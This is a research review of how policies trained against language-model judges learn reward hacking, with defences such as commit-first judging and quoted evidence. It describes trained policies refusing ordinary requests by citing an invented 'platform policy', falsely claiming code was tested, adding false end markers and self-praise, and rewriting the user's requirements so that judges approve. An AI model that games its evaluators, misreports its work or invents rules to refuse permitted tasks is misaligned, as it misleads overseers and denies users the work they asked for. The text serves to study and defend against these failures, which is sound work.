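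The experiments with logic puzzles and code come close to proving that a rule-based reward can make a model dishonest. The starting model and the tasks stayed the same while the reward changed, and whether the trained model stayed honest depended on the reward. The experiments used small models and a deliberately flawed reward, so they show what such a reward can do, but not how often developers use one.

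The evidence on language-model judges is less direct. *Gaming the Judge* found that invented progress made GPT-4o accept many more failed web tasks. Sediqin and colleagues also cite work by Advani and colleagues in which no language-model judge scored above 0.65 at detecting false claims of success, where 0.5 is again chance. Training models with such judges would give false reports an advantage. Wen and colleagues observed models inventing evidence after training, but the rewards used in that training imitated human judgments. None of the studies of agents' reports or citations described here varied the judge during training.

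A false claim by a deployed model doesn't by itself show that training with a judge caused it, because the model has learned from human text, example answers and several rewards, and outsiders seldom have the versions in between. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same agent tasks, one with a judge that reads only the final report and the other with a judge that also reads the log. If false reports of checks became common only in the first copy, the judge's lack of access to the log would be the cause.

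## Does a written rationale protect the judge, or does it repeat the claim?

A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a score can test a claim as it writes. If a response includes "I recalculated the pH and the figure holds", the judge can look for the calculation and ignore the sentence if there is none. But it can also restate the claim as its own finding, for example by writing that the response verifies its result, and then base the score on that.

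The most detailed evidence supports both expectations. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies against judges that reasoned and judges that did not. After training, a stronger reference judge gave low scores to the policies trained against non-reasoning judges and high scores to those trained against the larger reasoning judges. However, one of the high-scoring policies had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule against them and praise its own refusal. When reasoning about one such refusal, the reference judge repeated the praise almost word for word.

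### Reasoning helps on ordinary responses

Judges generally do better on standard tests when they reason first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested the same judges with and without a detailed explanation before the verdict. Without the explanation, their performance fell widely on both the easy and the hard part of the test, which measures the consistency of a judge's verdicts. Liu and colleagues found a similar benefit. When Qwen3-8B compared pairs of responses, it agreed with the reference judge 85.0% of the time with reasoning and 79.8% without.

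The responses in these tests came from models that had not adapted to the judge, whereas a policy adapts to its judge during training. A judge can therefore do well on a fixed set of responses and still reward the wrong thing after a thousand training steps.

### Training with and without reasoning

The reference judge in the experiment was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It provided scores from 0 to 9 for about 164,000 responses, and Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict these scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to output the number alone. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's thinking trace as well as its score. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

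$$r = \frac{81 - (\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where s is the reference judge's score and ŝ is the score from the judge in training. An exact match earns 1, a miss by three points earns 0.89, and an unusable answer earns −1. This second stage mainly taught the judges to produce well-formed output.

Each judge then supplied the reward for training policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The policies started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The reference judge supplied no reward and only scored the policies' answers to 1,000 separate prompts.

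When trained with non-reasoning judges, most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, but all the policies showed severe reward hacking under the reference judge by the end. Larger training judges generally led to a higher peak in the reference judge's scores and a later decline. Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent the reward hacking.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the training rewards again came close to the maximum, but this time the reference judge's scores also rose, slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues take the acceleration as a sign that the policies had discovered an effective strategy. The reference judge's scores fell for policies trained with a reasoning judge of only 1.7 billion parameters, although less severely than for those trained with the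 non-reasoning judge of the same size.

### What the Llama policy learned to write

One test prompt asks for at least 350 words about which habits a person should change to become successful. After 1,100 steps with the 4-billion reasoning judge, the policy based on Llama responded in five parts:

1. It refused, on the grounds that "platform policy" forbids it to write text of any kind.
2. It added a line marking the end of the response.
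3. Below that line, it commented that the refusal was correct and well explained.
4. It set out the supposed policy, which bans exactly what the user requested.
5. It repeated many times that the request broke the policy and that the refusal was right.

The training judge and the reference judge both approved of this policy's responses, so it was a success by the measure that had exposed the other policies. Liu and colleagues discovered that it had stopped doing the task only by reading 100 of its responses, all of which used the same strategy.

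The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not part of the experiment. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, and 39.1% on difficult user requests. The policies that started from the two Qwen models did not do as well, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the difference in starting model. A reasoning judge therefore doesn't lead every policy to an equally effective exploit.

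### How the reference judge arrived at a 9

The paper prints the reference judge's full reasoning about the refusal to write about habits. The judge's instructions were to treat everything between two markers as the response. A rule labelled important also required the judge to check whether the response was crafted to obtain a high score and, if so, to consider it very poor. Liu and colleagues added that rule after policies in preliminary runs produced such responses.

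In its trace, the judge begins with the user's request and then writes that "the policy" disallows a 350-word essay. No such policy appears in the user's prompt or the grading instructions. The judge took it from the response. The word "essay" probably came from there too, since the user asked only for a minimum of 350 words.

Next, the judge quotes the response, but only up to the false end marker. It doesn't treat the praise and the invented policy below the marker as part of the response, although under its instructions they are part of it. The marker seems to have led the judge to read the rest of the text as background information about the task.

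The response said of itself that it "correctly refused the task, gave a clear reason, and offered alternatives". In its evaluation, the judge used the same words, except that it wrote "request" instead of "task".

The judge has already suggested a score of 9 when it gets to the rule that a response should contain no more and no less than the user asked for. A refusal plainly fails this rule, but the judge writes that because the essay is not allowed, a refusal is the correct response and therefore complies.

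Finally, the judge writes "There's no adversarial content" and gives a 9. This is itself a claimed verification, because the judge doesn't check the response for such content anywhere earlier in the trace.

Liu and colleagues changed the format, wording and structure of the judge's prompt, described this pattern in it, and added rules to the higher-priority system prompt. The reference judge still failed to detect the strategy, even though its developers had trained it with planted instructions in mind.

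The trace comes from the reference judge, not the smaller judge that supplied the reward. The smaller judge had learned from the reference judge's traces, so it may well have reasoned similarly.

### Requirements that the user never set

In another run, Liu and colleagues trained the same Llama model with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses. The resulting policy scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing and 86.2% on its difficult requests. OpenAI's o3, a far more capable model, scored 92.4% and 86.8%.

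One request was for a Python script that saves a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. The policy wrote a short script and stated, under a heading about verification, that it had been "tested on macOS". That can't be true of the script as printed, because it formats the result of a division as if it were a whole number, which makes Python stop with an error.

The policy then restated the user's request with extra demands, including two exact headings, one particular script and the word "done" at the end. It wrote a second version that met these demands, called it correct and complete, and kept going with many false end markers and repetitions.

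Arena-Hard instructs the judge to write its own answer to such requests before evaluating the others. GPT-4.1 copied the policy's second script line for line as its answer, so this instruction doesn't guarantee an independent answer. GPT-4.1 then listed seven user requirements, all of which came from the policy's response, and marked o3-mini's competing script as incorrect for failing to meet them.

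GPT-4.1 also wrote that the policy's response "includes nothing extra", although it contained long repetitions. The policy had claimed that its output contained no unnecessary information. GPT-4.1 gave the response the strongest available verdict, rating it significantly better.

The rationale would look careful to a reader who saw nothing else. GPT-4.1 lists the requirements, checks both responses against them, and discusses correctness, helpfulness, relevance and concision under separate headings. Its conclusion follows from its list of requirements, but that list is wrong. The reference judge made a similar mistake with the refusal. In both cases the policy changed how the judge interpreted the task, and the judge then reasoned fairly competently about the wrong task.

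Such an attack is harder to resist than a plain boast. A judge can test the statement "this response is complete" by comparing the response with the request. But if the response also supplies a false version of the request, and the judge uses that version for the comparison, the statement will appear to be true.

### Why closer agreement did not make the judges safe

Liu and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely each pointwise judge agreed with the reference judge on 738 ordinary responses. On their scale, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. These scores predicted poorly what happened in training.

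| Training judge | Agreement | Policies under the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, without the reference judge's traces | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, without the reference judge's traces | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the reference judge's traces | 85.9 | High scores |
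| 8B, reasoning, trained on the reference judge's traces | 89.3 | High scores |

Training with the judge that had the highest agreement in the table led to reward hacking, while training with a judge almost four points lower produced policies that the reference judge rated highly. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by less than one point in agreement, but their policies had very different results, so reasoning alone was not enough. Both successful judges had learned to reason as the reference judge does.

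A likely explanation is that a judge trained on these traces also acquires the reference judge's weaknesses. Training pushes any policy toward responses that its training judge overrates. An audit by the reference judge detects this when the mistakes are unique to the training judge, but not when both judges share them, because the reference judge then overrates the same responses. The measure of agreement can't show whether the judges share mistakes, because it treats every score from the reference judge as correct and covers only ordinary responses.

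The amount of reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained two more 8-billion-parameter judges on shorter traces from the reference judge. Judges that averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning had agreement of 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3. Policies trained with the shortest-reasoning judge reached high training rewards sooner and hacked the reward more severely. Those trained with the middle judge were better, especially the ones from Qwen2.5, but on average they did not match those trained with the longest-reasoning judge. The shortest-reasoning judge also had fewer training examples, about 125,000 compared with 165,000, which may partly explain its weakness.

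Longer reasoning thus seems to have blocked the easier exploits, but the Llama policy eventually found one that even a judge with long reasoning accepted. A developer who measured progress by the reference judge's scores would have preferred the longest reasoning and, in the Llama run, ended up with a policy that refuses to write.

### Did the self-praise do any of the work?

The Llama policy's response combined a refusal, a false end marker, an invented policy and self-praise. Liu and colleagues report no test that removes one of these parts and keeps the others. The policy also used the combination too consistently for a natural comparison between responses with and without each part. It is therefore unclear how much the self-praise contributed to the high scores, if at all.

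The invented policy probably mattered more, because the judge might have called the refusal to write about habits correct on the basis of that policy alone. Without the policy, the refusal is simply a failure to answer, and praising it gives the judge no reason to think otherwise. The model trained on pairs of responses succeeded without refusing, but it also used false end markers, self-praise and a false account of what the user wanted.

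The judge's wording closely matches the response's, but that doesn't prove that the repeated sentence raised the score. Giving a clear reason and offering alternatives are obvious things to say about a good refusal, so the judge might have described it that way even without that sentence. The policy saw only the judges' scores during training, not their reasoning, but trial and error could have led it towards phrases that fit that reasoning.

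GPT-4.1's rationale is equally inconclusive about claimed verification. It never mentions the claim that the script had been tested, and the false requirements are enough to explain the verdict.

Without any further model training, a researcher could delete the praise from each of the 100 responses and have the same judge grade them again. Deleting the invented policy, the end marker and the claims, one at a time and then in combination, would show which of them the score depends on.

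### Do a judge's written reasons report what moved it?

Rationales often omit what influenced the verdict, so reading them cannot replace such tests. *The Silent Judge* found that verdicts shifted with labels such as "human" and "LLM", but none of the judges' justifications cited a label as the reason.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges. The judges compared 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts, choosing the better response in each pair and giving a short reason. They preferred responses labelled as an expert's work to those labelled "human", but mentioned such labels in at most about 2% of their reasons.

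Date labels had larger effects. On the creative texts, Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the dates, but it chose the first response 71 percentage points more often when that response was labeled 2025 and the second 1950 than when the dates were reversed.

On the factual explanations, two judges mentioned the date more often, Gemma-3-27B in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3-235B in 57%, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. Writing down an irrelevant cue didn't stop them from using it. On the creative texts, the same judges mentioned the date in 0% and 5% of their reasons, and their choices still shifted by about 30 points.

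In this study, the output format put the choice before the reason, so the reason explained a verdict already given and could not have changed it. Reasoning that comes first might be more revealing, since the judge can use it to reach the decision.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a cue within the text itself. They rewrote one of two equivalent summaries in a more assertive tone without changing its facts, then had five small judges (7 to 9 billion parameters) compare the pair using three methods. In the first, the judges gave a direct verdict with a short explanation. In the second, they evaluated accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, they wrote notes with quotations for each criterion, then had to base their scores on those notes alone.

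| Method | Shift towards the assertive summary | Explanations that echo the assertive tone |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 4 to 11 points | 48–67% |
| Evaluation by criteria | 8 to 14 points | 50–70% |
| Notes with quotations first | 0 to 2 points | 18–26% |

The judges were more susceptible when they evaluated by criteria than when they gave a direct verdict. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that an assertive tone earns too much credit under criteria such as fluency. If so, a confident claim could gain undue credit under several criteria at once, which would matter for rubric-based training, where a judge considers many.

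The result is tentative because the ranges cover the five judges without confidence intervals, and the judges are small by current standards. In the printed prompt for evaluation by criteria, the verdict also comes before the explanation, so it is unclear how much the judges reasoned before deciding. Requiring quotations led to more ties, and a tie was the right answer for these pairs. This can't fully explain the small shifts in the third row, though, because evaluation by criteria also produced many ties when there was no cue.

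### Reasoning against a false authority

Whether reasoning helps may depend on whether the judge can work out the right answer. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared two models that answer directly, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, with their reasoning counterparts, DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to reason like R1.

The models answered 100 exam questions per subject, choosing among ten answers for each. The experimenters then added a statement that attributed a wrong answer to an expert. The table shows the share of correct choices without and with this statement.

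| Subject | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasons) | Llama 3.3 | Llama trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60% → 33% | 94% → 91% | 41% → 29% | 57% → 38% |
| Chemistry | 51% → 20% | 91% → 78% | 40% → 20% | 40% → 38% |
| History | 67% → 49% | 69% → 52% | 69% → 52% | 61% → 29% |
| Psychology | 78% → 66% | 82% → 70% | 76% → 70% | 71% → 45% |

The false authority reduced R1's accuracy far less than V3's in mathematics and chemistry, where R1 could already solve many more of the questions. In history and psychology, where R1 started out only slightly better, the two models lost almost the same amount of accuracy. Reasoning seems to have protected R1 where it led to the answer, rather than by making R1 more sceptical of experts in general.

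The Llama pair doesn't follow this pattern. The reasoning version lost more accuracy than the original in three of the four subjects, including mathematics, where it had started out more accurate. In chemistry its accuracy barely changed, even though it kept the same answer on only 42% of the questions. We therefore can't treat R1's advantage as a general property of reasoning models.

These were exam questions rather than responses to grade. On pairs of responses with a human preference, citing an invented authority in support of the worse response changed average accuracy by two points or less in three datasets and raised it by eight points in the fourth. The increase fits the earlier finding that a citation can make some models doubt a claim. The history exam results are the more worrying comparison for open-ended tasks, because a judge often can't settle the quality of a business plan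 or an essay by calculation.

Wang, Lou and colleagues also examined phrases that imitate reflection. They noticed that the DeepSeek models tended to prefer the later of two responses, and suspected that these models treated the earlier text as preliminary thinking and the later text as the conclusion. To test this, they inserted a phrase like "wait, let me think about it" between the responses, and the preference for the later one grew. DeepSeek-V3 behaved similarly although it doesn't reason before answering, so the effect isn't limited to reasoning models. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes this "superficial reflection" among the biases in its benchmark for judges.

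The phrase appeared between the responses, where a policy normally can't write. A policy that opened its response with such a phrase might benefit when the judge reads that response second. The experiment doesn't test this, or the effect of phrases like "let me double-check" in a response that the judge grades alone. In *Gaming the Judge*, visible self-checks had the smallest effect.

Telling the models to check for bias and correct it raised their average accuracy on the chemistry questions under false authority from 39% to 55%, about the level without the expert's statement. The ordinary Llama model gained the most, 28 points, while the reasoning model R1 gained 9. These figures don't support Wang, Lou and colleagues' conclusion that such reflection suits reasoning models particularly well. On the preference pairs, the instruction raised average accuracy by only one point.

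In one of their examples, a history question asked about the long-term effects of the emancipation of the Russian serfs, and the prompt cited an invented Harvard professor in support of the answer that serfs had abandoned farming. In the published summary of its trace, R1's reasoning first includes the point that most serfs remained in the countryside, which counts against this answer. It then expresses hesitation about contradicting a professor, and R1 chooses the answer anyway, with a statement that it isn't confident. Unlike the short reasons that Marioriyad and colleagues collected, R1's reasoning mentions what changed its answer.

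## Does it help if the judge commits to its own answer first?

A judge that reads a response before working out its own answer may adopt the response's answer. One remedy is to have the judge solve the task and commit to its answer first, then accept a response only if the two answers match. Gozel (2026) calls this commit-first judging in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, which builds on an experiment by Zhou with grade-school mathematics. Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer while looking at the response, and 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first.

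If the judge answers the task first and grades a response only on whether its answer matches, a claim like "I have verified this solution" doesn't raise the grade by itself. This works only when the judge can solve the task and the task has an answer that can be matched, which essays and advice seldom have.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

Zhou used the same model, Qwen3-4B, as both policy and judge. In each of two rounds, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. The judge scored each answer without an answer key. Training then made the answers the judge accepted more likely and those it rejected less likely. Zhou audited the result by checking the policy's answers to 1,319 separate problems against the true answers, which neither the judge nor the training used.

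The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. Judges from other developers also accepted more of the wrong answers after training, with the rate rising from 48% to 57% for a Llama model and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model. The policy's wrong answers had therefore become more convincing in general, not just to Qwen3-4B.

Accuracy was this low because the policy had to answer in a fixed format without reasoning first. The same model solved 93% of the problems when it was allowed to reason. Without reasoning, it gave many wrong answers that the judge could accept, which made the effect easy to see but also larger than it would be with a policy that is usually right.

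### How far the pass rate can exceed accuracy

Let a be the policy's accuracy, FPR the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FNR the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge passes a(1 − FNR) of all answers because they are right and it recognises this, and (1 − a)FPR although they are wrong. Subtracting the accuracy from this pass rate gives

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,\text{FNR} \le 1-a$$

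The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer, so with Zhou's accuracy of 0.209, it can't exceed 0.791. The measured gap after training was 0.735, so the judge must have accepted at least 93% of the wrong answers.

If the policy were right 90% of the time, the gap could be at most 0.10, even if the judge accepted every wrong answer. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a judge is sound, because the policy may just seldom be wrong.

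### Recomputing while the response is in view

Zhou compared several ways of using Qwen3-4B as a judge on the trained policy's answers.

| What the judge does | Wrong answers accepted | Problems in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the answer it sees | about 89% | 128 |
| Recomputes with the answer in view, and rejects if uncertain | 71.9% | 128 |
| Commits to its own answer first, with the policy's answer in view | 1.2% | 128 |
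| Solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer | 1.0–1.2% | 1,319 |

The smaller test included only about 90 wrong answers, so 1.2% corresponds to a single mistake. The larger test, with over 1,000 wrong answers, is much stronger evidence for the low rate. The judge still accepted 97% of the right answers when it solved the problems without seeing the policy's answer, so it did not achieve the low rate by rejecting everything.

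The third row is the most informative because the policy's answer stayed in the prompt. The judge had to write "My answer:" and a result before comparing, and could accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. Zhou concludes that the commitment is what matters, and that hiding the response is just one way to enforce it. An 8-billion-parameter Llama judge also improved greatly, accepting only 3.5% of wrong answers once it had to commit first.

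Extra reasoning may explain part of the improvement. Zhou limited the ordinary judge's output to 256 tokens, which leaves little room to solve a word problem and also explain a score. The committing judge gave the right answer 97% of the time, so it evidently had room to work the problem out. In a later comparison, the judge that solved problems on its own could use reasoning and up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge again had 256. A fairer test would give both judges the same token limit.

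The ineffective version is common. Gozel examined the default judge prompts in eight widely used evaluation packages. Of 24 prompts for tasks where an answer can be right or wrong, nine told the judge to work through the problem with the response already in view, and none made the judge commit to an answer first. Gozel traced all nine to a single prompt through a copied typing error.

### The ceiling set by the judge's own skill

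Suppose the judge's answer doesn't depend on the response, and it accepts only matches. It can then accept a wrong response only when its own answer is wrong too, so

$$\text{FPR} \le 1 - s$$

where s is the judge's accuracy when it solves the problems itself. Zhou calls this the independence bound. With s at 0.93, such a judge could accept at most about 7% of wrong answers. The measured rate of around 1% is lower still because the judge's wrong answer also has to be the same wrong number as the policy's.

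The judge that recomputed with the response in view accepted 71.9%, about ten times the ceiling, so its verdicts can't have come from comparing the response with an independent solution. Zhou attributes the excess to anchoring, in which the response under review pulls the judge's own view of the right answer towards it. The term comes from research on human judgment, where people's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studies a related effect, how earlier scores influence a judge's new score. The paper tested step-by-step reasoning and an explicit warning as remedies in one combination of model and task, and neither reduced the effect.

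An excess over the ceiling shows that the response influenced the verdict, but not how. The judge may have recomputed the answer with the response affecting its calculation, or it may not have recomputed it. In the second case, the judge's claim to have solved the problem would itself be a claimed verification.

A developer can use the bound as a test on any set of tasks with known answers by having the judge solve the tasks and then measuring how many wrong responses it accepts. Both measurements must use the same tasks, because if the policy mostly fails on hard problems, the judge's accuracy on easy ones would make the ceiling look lower than it is.

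### Using the judge's own answer as the reward

Zhou repeated the training, but had the judge solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer and rewarded the policy only if the two answers matched. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the audits, so the true acceptance rate for wrong answers is below about 1% with 95% confidence. With the ordinary judge as the reward, that rate rose from 65% to 89% on the same problems.

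With the new reward, the pass rate no longer rose without a rise in accuracy, but accuracy itself hardly changed. A control run that rewarded truly correct answers also did little for accuracy, so the judge probably didn't cause the lack of improvement.

A second policy, Gemma-3-12B, gave similar results, though the problem didn't arise in every run. When it trained on its own verdicts, the pass rate rose clearly in three of five runs, from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86, while accuracy stayed near 0.24. With Qwen3-4B's independent solutions as the reward, none of three runs showed such a rise. However, one of those three repeated a run in which the ordinary reward had caused no rise either, so only two are evidence that the new reward prevents it.

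A panel of three judge models that had to agree unanimously still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, and 73% once its verdict was used as the training reward.

These results come from one author's preprint and concern wrong answers that were plausible rather than openly self-promoting. Zhou doesn't report how often the policy claimed that its answers were correct or checked. The experiment shows that an exact match removes the reward for a convincing wrong answer, and a claim of correctness should fail for the same reason. The experiment doesn't measure how much a claim alone would have influenced the ordinary judge.

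### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Code is a harder case because two correct programs can look entirely different. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, then had a judge, Qwen3-8B, choose the best. The judge passed far more of its chosen programs than hidden tests did, a gap of 0.378. When it had to sketch its own solution first, the gap fell to 0.227, a much smaller improvement than in mathematics.

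With the 1.7-billion-parameter version as judge, committing to an answer first widened the gap from 0.588 to 0.637. This judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, so they were a poor standard for comparison.

Gozel found the same weakness in a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. In each of twelve rounds, another model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote eight versions of a short Python program, and the two with the highest scores became the starting point for the next round. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from the judge. Hidden tests checked whether each program worked. The table shows how many of the 96 programs in each run scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the hidden tests.

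| Task | Ordinary judging, two runs | Commit-first judging, two runs | Judge's own solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 | Correct |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 | Wrong |

In the first task, the typical faulty program merged intervals that don't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge found the responsible line, described correctly what it did, and cited this as a reason for a perfect score, because it mistakenly treated the behaviour as a requirement of the task. A detailed and accurate description of the code therefore didn't prevent the wrong score.

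In the second task, the judge's own program wrongly accepted malformed text. One commit-first run ended with programs that passed 66.7% of the hidden checks, the same share as the judge's program, though their average score was 0.99. The other run ended with programs that passed 95.8%, more than the judge's own. Under ordinary judging, both runs had recovered to fully correct programs by the last round. A policy optimised towards the judge's answer can therefore learn the judge's mistakes.

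Gozel proposes checking beforehand whether the judge can do the task. Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in one of three attempts and the duration task in none. The much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task in all three, and was fooled by only 4 of 96 programs even under ordinary judging. The check cost about 15 pence for the larger model. It needs tests that the judge hasn't seen, which are easier to obtain for code than for advice.

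The success on the interval task may be partly luck. The judge solves the task only once, at the start of a run, so a judge that succeeds in one attempt out of three could easily have committed to a wrong program. The evidence is also limited, because only two of Gozel's four tasks produced any programs that scored well but failed the hidden tests. Gozel's own rule for admitting tasks would have excluded all four, three of them because the hidden tests were too coarse.

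### Grading work without a single right answer

A literature search found no study that trained a policy on essays, advice or research answers using a judge that had first committed to its own answer. The closest test on writing, *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025), used fixed judges. It gave eleven models their own earlier answers as references when they judged other models' answers.

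Researchers measured the correlation between a judge's success at answering a question and its success at judging someone else's answer to it, controlling for whether that answer was right. On the writing questions of MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations with human preference labels, the correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.93 for Llama 3.1 405B when the judge had its own answer to refer to, and it rose for every other judge too. Having its own answer made a judge more reliable when that answer was right and less reliable when it was wrong. On a set of difficult exam questions, the method beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for models that could answer more than half of the questions themselves.

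Even the writing test needed a correct answer for each item, and MT-Bench's labels record which of two responses people preferred. The test therefore seems to measure agreement with those preferences. It doesn't show what happens when a judge writes an essay and then compares it with another essay.

Arena-Hard comes closer to ordinary open-ended grading. For difficult user requests, the judge must write its own answer first and then compare both responses with it. For creative writing, the judge isn't told to do this. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the Llama policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge still scored 86.2% on the difficult requests, almost as high as on creative writing. Before an adjustment for style, it scored 97.2% on the difficult requests and 99.2% on creative writing.

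The policy that had learned to refuse requests scored about 50 points lower on the difficult requests than on creative writing. The harder comparison could explain much of the drop, since the two parts of the benchmark use different prompts and opponents, and Gemini 2.5, which did not use the refusal trick, also scored 29 points lower. The judge's own answer may also have contributed, because a judge that has just answered a request has good reason to doubt that answering is forbidden.

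In Zhou's mathematics test, the judge could accept only an answer that matched its own. On Arena-Hard, the judge, GPT-4.1, also wrote its own answer first, then weighed helpfulness, relevance and concision with no fixed weighting. It could consider its own answer, but its verdict did not have to follow from it.

GPT-4.1 also saw both responses before it wrote anything, so it could copy the policy's script as its own answer. Commitment can work when the judge sees the response first, as it did for Zhou's judge. However, the policy that wrote those responses had trained against a judge that only scored answers, so its training didn't reward influencing a judge that commits to its own answer. In Zhou's reward runs and Gozel's searches, the judge solved the task without seeing any response. Neither study therefore shows that commitment would still work if a policy trained against a judge that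 sees the response first. Such a judge might copy the policy's script, as GPT-4.1 did.

A developer can easily hide the responses by asking for the judge's answer in a separate call. This would have prevented the copying, but the judge must still compare its answer with the responses, and two good business plans may have little in common. If the judge decides freely whether a different plan is just as good, claims in the response can influence that decision again. If it rewards similarity to its own plan instead, it penalises better plans and pushes the policy towards its own opinions.

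Committing to an answer first could still help with the parts of an open-ended response that can be compared with the judge's own answer. Before reading an explanation of how pH depends on temperature, a judge could calculate the pH of pure water at 50 °C, get 6.63, and then compare that with the figure in the response. The sentence "I recalculated the pH at 50 °C and the figure holds" would then have no effect on that part of the grade. The judge would still have to assess the clarity of the explanation with the response in view.

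Zhou suggests extending the method to open-ended work through rubrics or executable tests that the judge commits to in advance. A fixed rubric stops a response from changing the criteria, as the policy did when it added requirements to the request for a script. But the judge must still read the response to decide whether it meets each criterion, and the policy that claimed to meet "the rubric criteria" got full marks at that step.

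## What makes a judge stop paying for claims?

A judge can be required to point to the content that earns each mark, rather than credit what a response claims about itself. When Wang, Shi and colleagues regraded their imitation-trained policy's responses this way, the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Of the defences in this section, this one has the most direct evidence of working against self-advocacy, but the researchers applied it to finished responses and didn't use it as a training reward. Developers have tried several of the other defences in training, mostly against other exploits.

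### Quoting evidence for each criterion

The fullest version of the procedure is the one that Wang, Shi and colleagues wrote for GPT-4o-mini, which graded their final comparisons:

1. The judge receives the response with numbered lines, together with the rubric and its weights.
2. It gives two verdicts on each criterion. The first is what an ordinary grader would decide, and the second ignores any text aimed at the grader.
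3. It quotes one or two supporting passages with their line numbers. If the support lies in the response as a whole, it says so and quotes nothing.
4. A script checks that each quotation matches the cited line exactly, including capitals and punctuation.
5. The judge decides whether the response clearly substitutes surface compliance for content. Only in such cases, and only with high confidence, can the second verdict withdraw credit that the first one gave.
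6. The final score combines the verdicts using the rubric's original weights.

The prompt lists five shortcuts: mentioning the rubric or the grader, vouching for the response's quality without support, outlining an answer without giving it, repeating the rubric's keywords, and padding. It also lists things the judge must not treat as shortcuts, including headings, summaries, completed derivations, weak prose and ordinary mistakes. A wrong derivation can still fail a criterion that requires a correct one, but it doesn't count as an attempt to fool the grader.

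The script checks that a quotation exists, not that it supports the verdict. In the response about the Boltzmann distribution, the policy wrote that "the final Boltzmann distribution is derived". The script would accept an exact quotation of those words, so the judge itself has to recognise that the sentence only describes a derivation. This may be why the quotation check added so little to the fall in the earlier regrading.

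Requiring a judge to quote evidence also fails to cover criteria about the whole response, such as completeness and organisation. The judge has no specific passage to quote for these qualities, and they are the easiest for a policy to claim.

Quoting also uses more tokens. The training judge had only 512 tokens for all its true-or-false verdicts. With a rubric of 20 criteria, that leaves about 25 tokens per criterion, too few for a quotation and an explanation. The judge would need a much higher limit for every response in training.

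### Criteria that penalise self-evaluation

A developer can also make self-evaluation lower a response's score. *AdvancedIF* (He and colleagues, 2025), a project on following detailed instructions, uses one model to generate a rubric for each instruction and trains another to check responses against it. Its policies learned to write long self-evaluations, so He and colleagues added criteria against them. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe these as a fixed set of negative criteria for known failures, and point out that someone has to write them.

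*AdvancedIF* reports that its method as a whole clearly improved instruction following, but that result doesn't show how often the self-evaluations came back. Huang and colleagues used a harsher rule, scoring any response that contained self-praise as zero, but they also don't report how often self-praise occurred before and after the rule.

How large the penalty has to be depends on what the claim earns. Suppose a claim wins criteria with a total weight of w in a share p of cases. The judge notices the unsupported claim in a share d of cases and then deducts v. On average, the claim stops paying when

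$$d\,v > p\,w$$

In the pH rubric, the criterion on reporting the temperature has a weight of 4. If a narrow claim wins this criterion half the time and the judge notices the claim in 80% of cases, the penalty must be larger than 2.5 to deter it. A broader claim such as "every part of the question now has a complete answer" might win all three criteria half the time. Their weights total 23, so the penalty would have to exceed about 14.4. A fixed penalty large enough to deter the narrow claim could therefore be too small to deter the broad one.

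The penalty also relies on the same judge that the claims can mislead. Training can lead a policy to use wording that the judge doesn't detect as self-evaluation, or to drop the explicit claims and keep a confident tone, which was enough to sway the judges in *Gaming the Judge*.

### Removing text and telling the judge what to ignore

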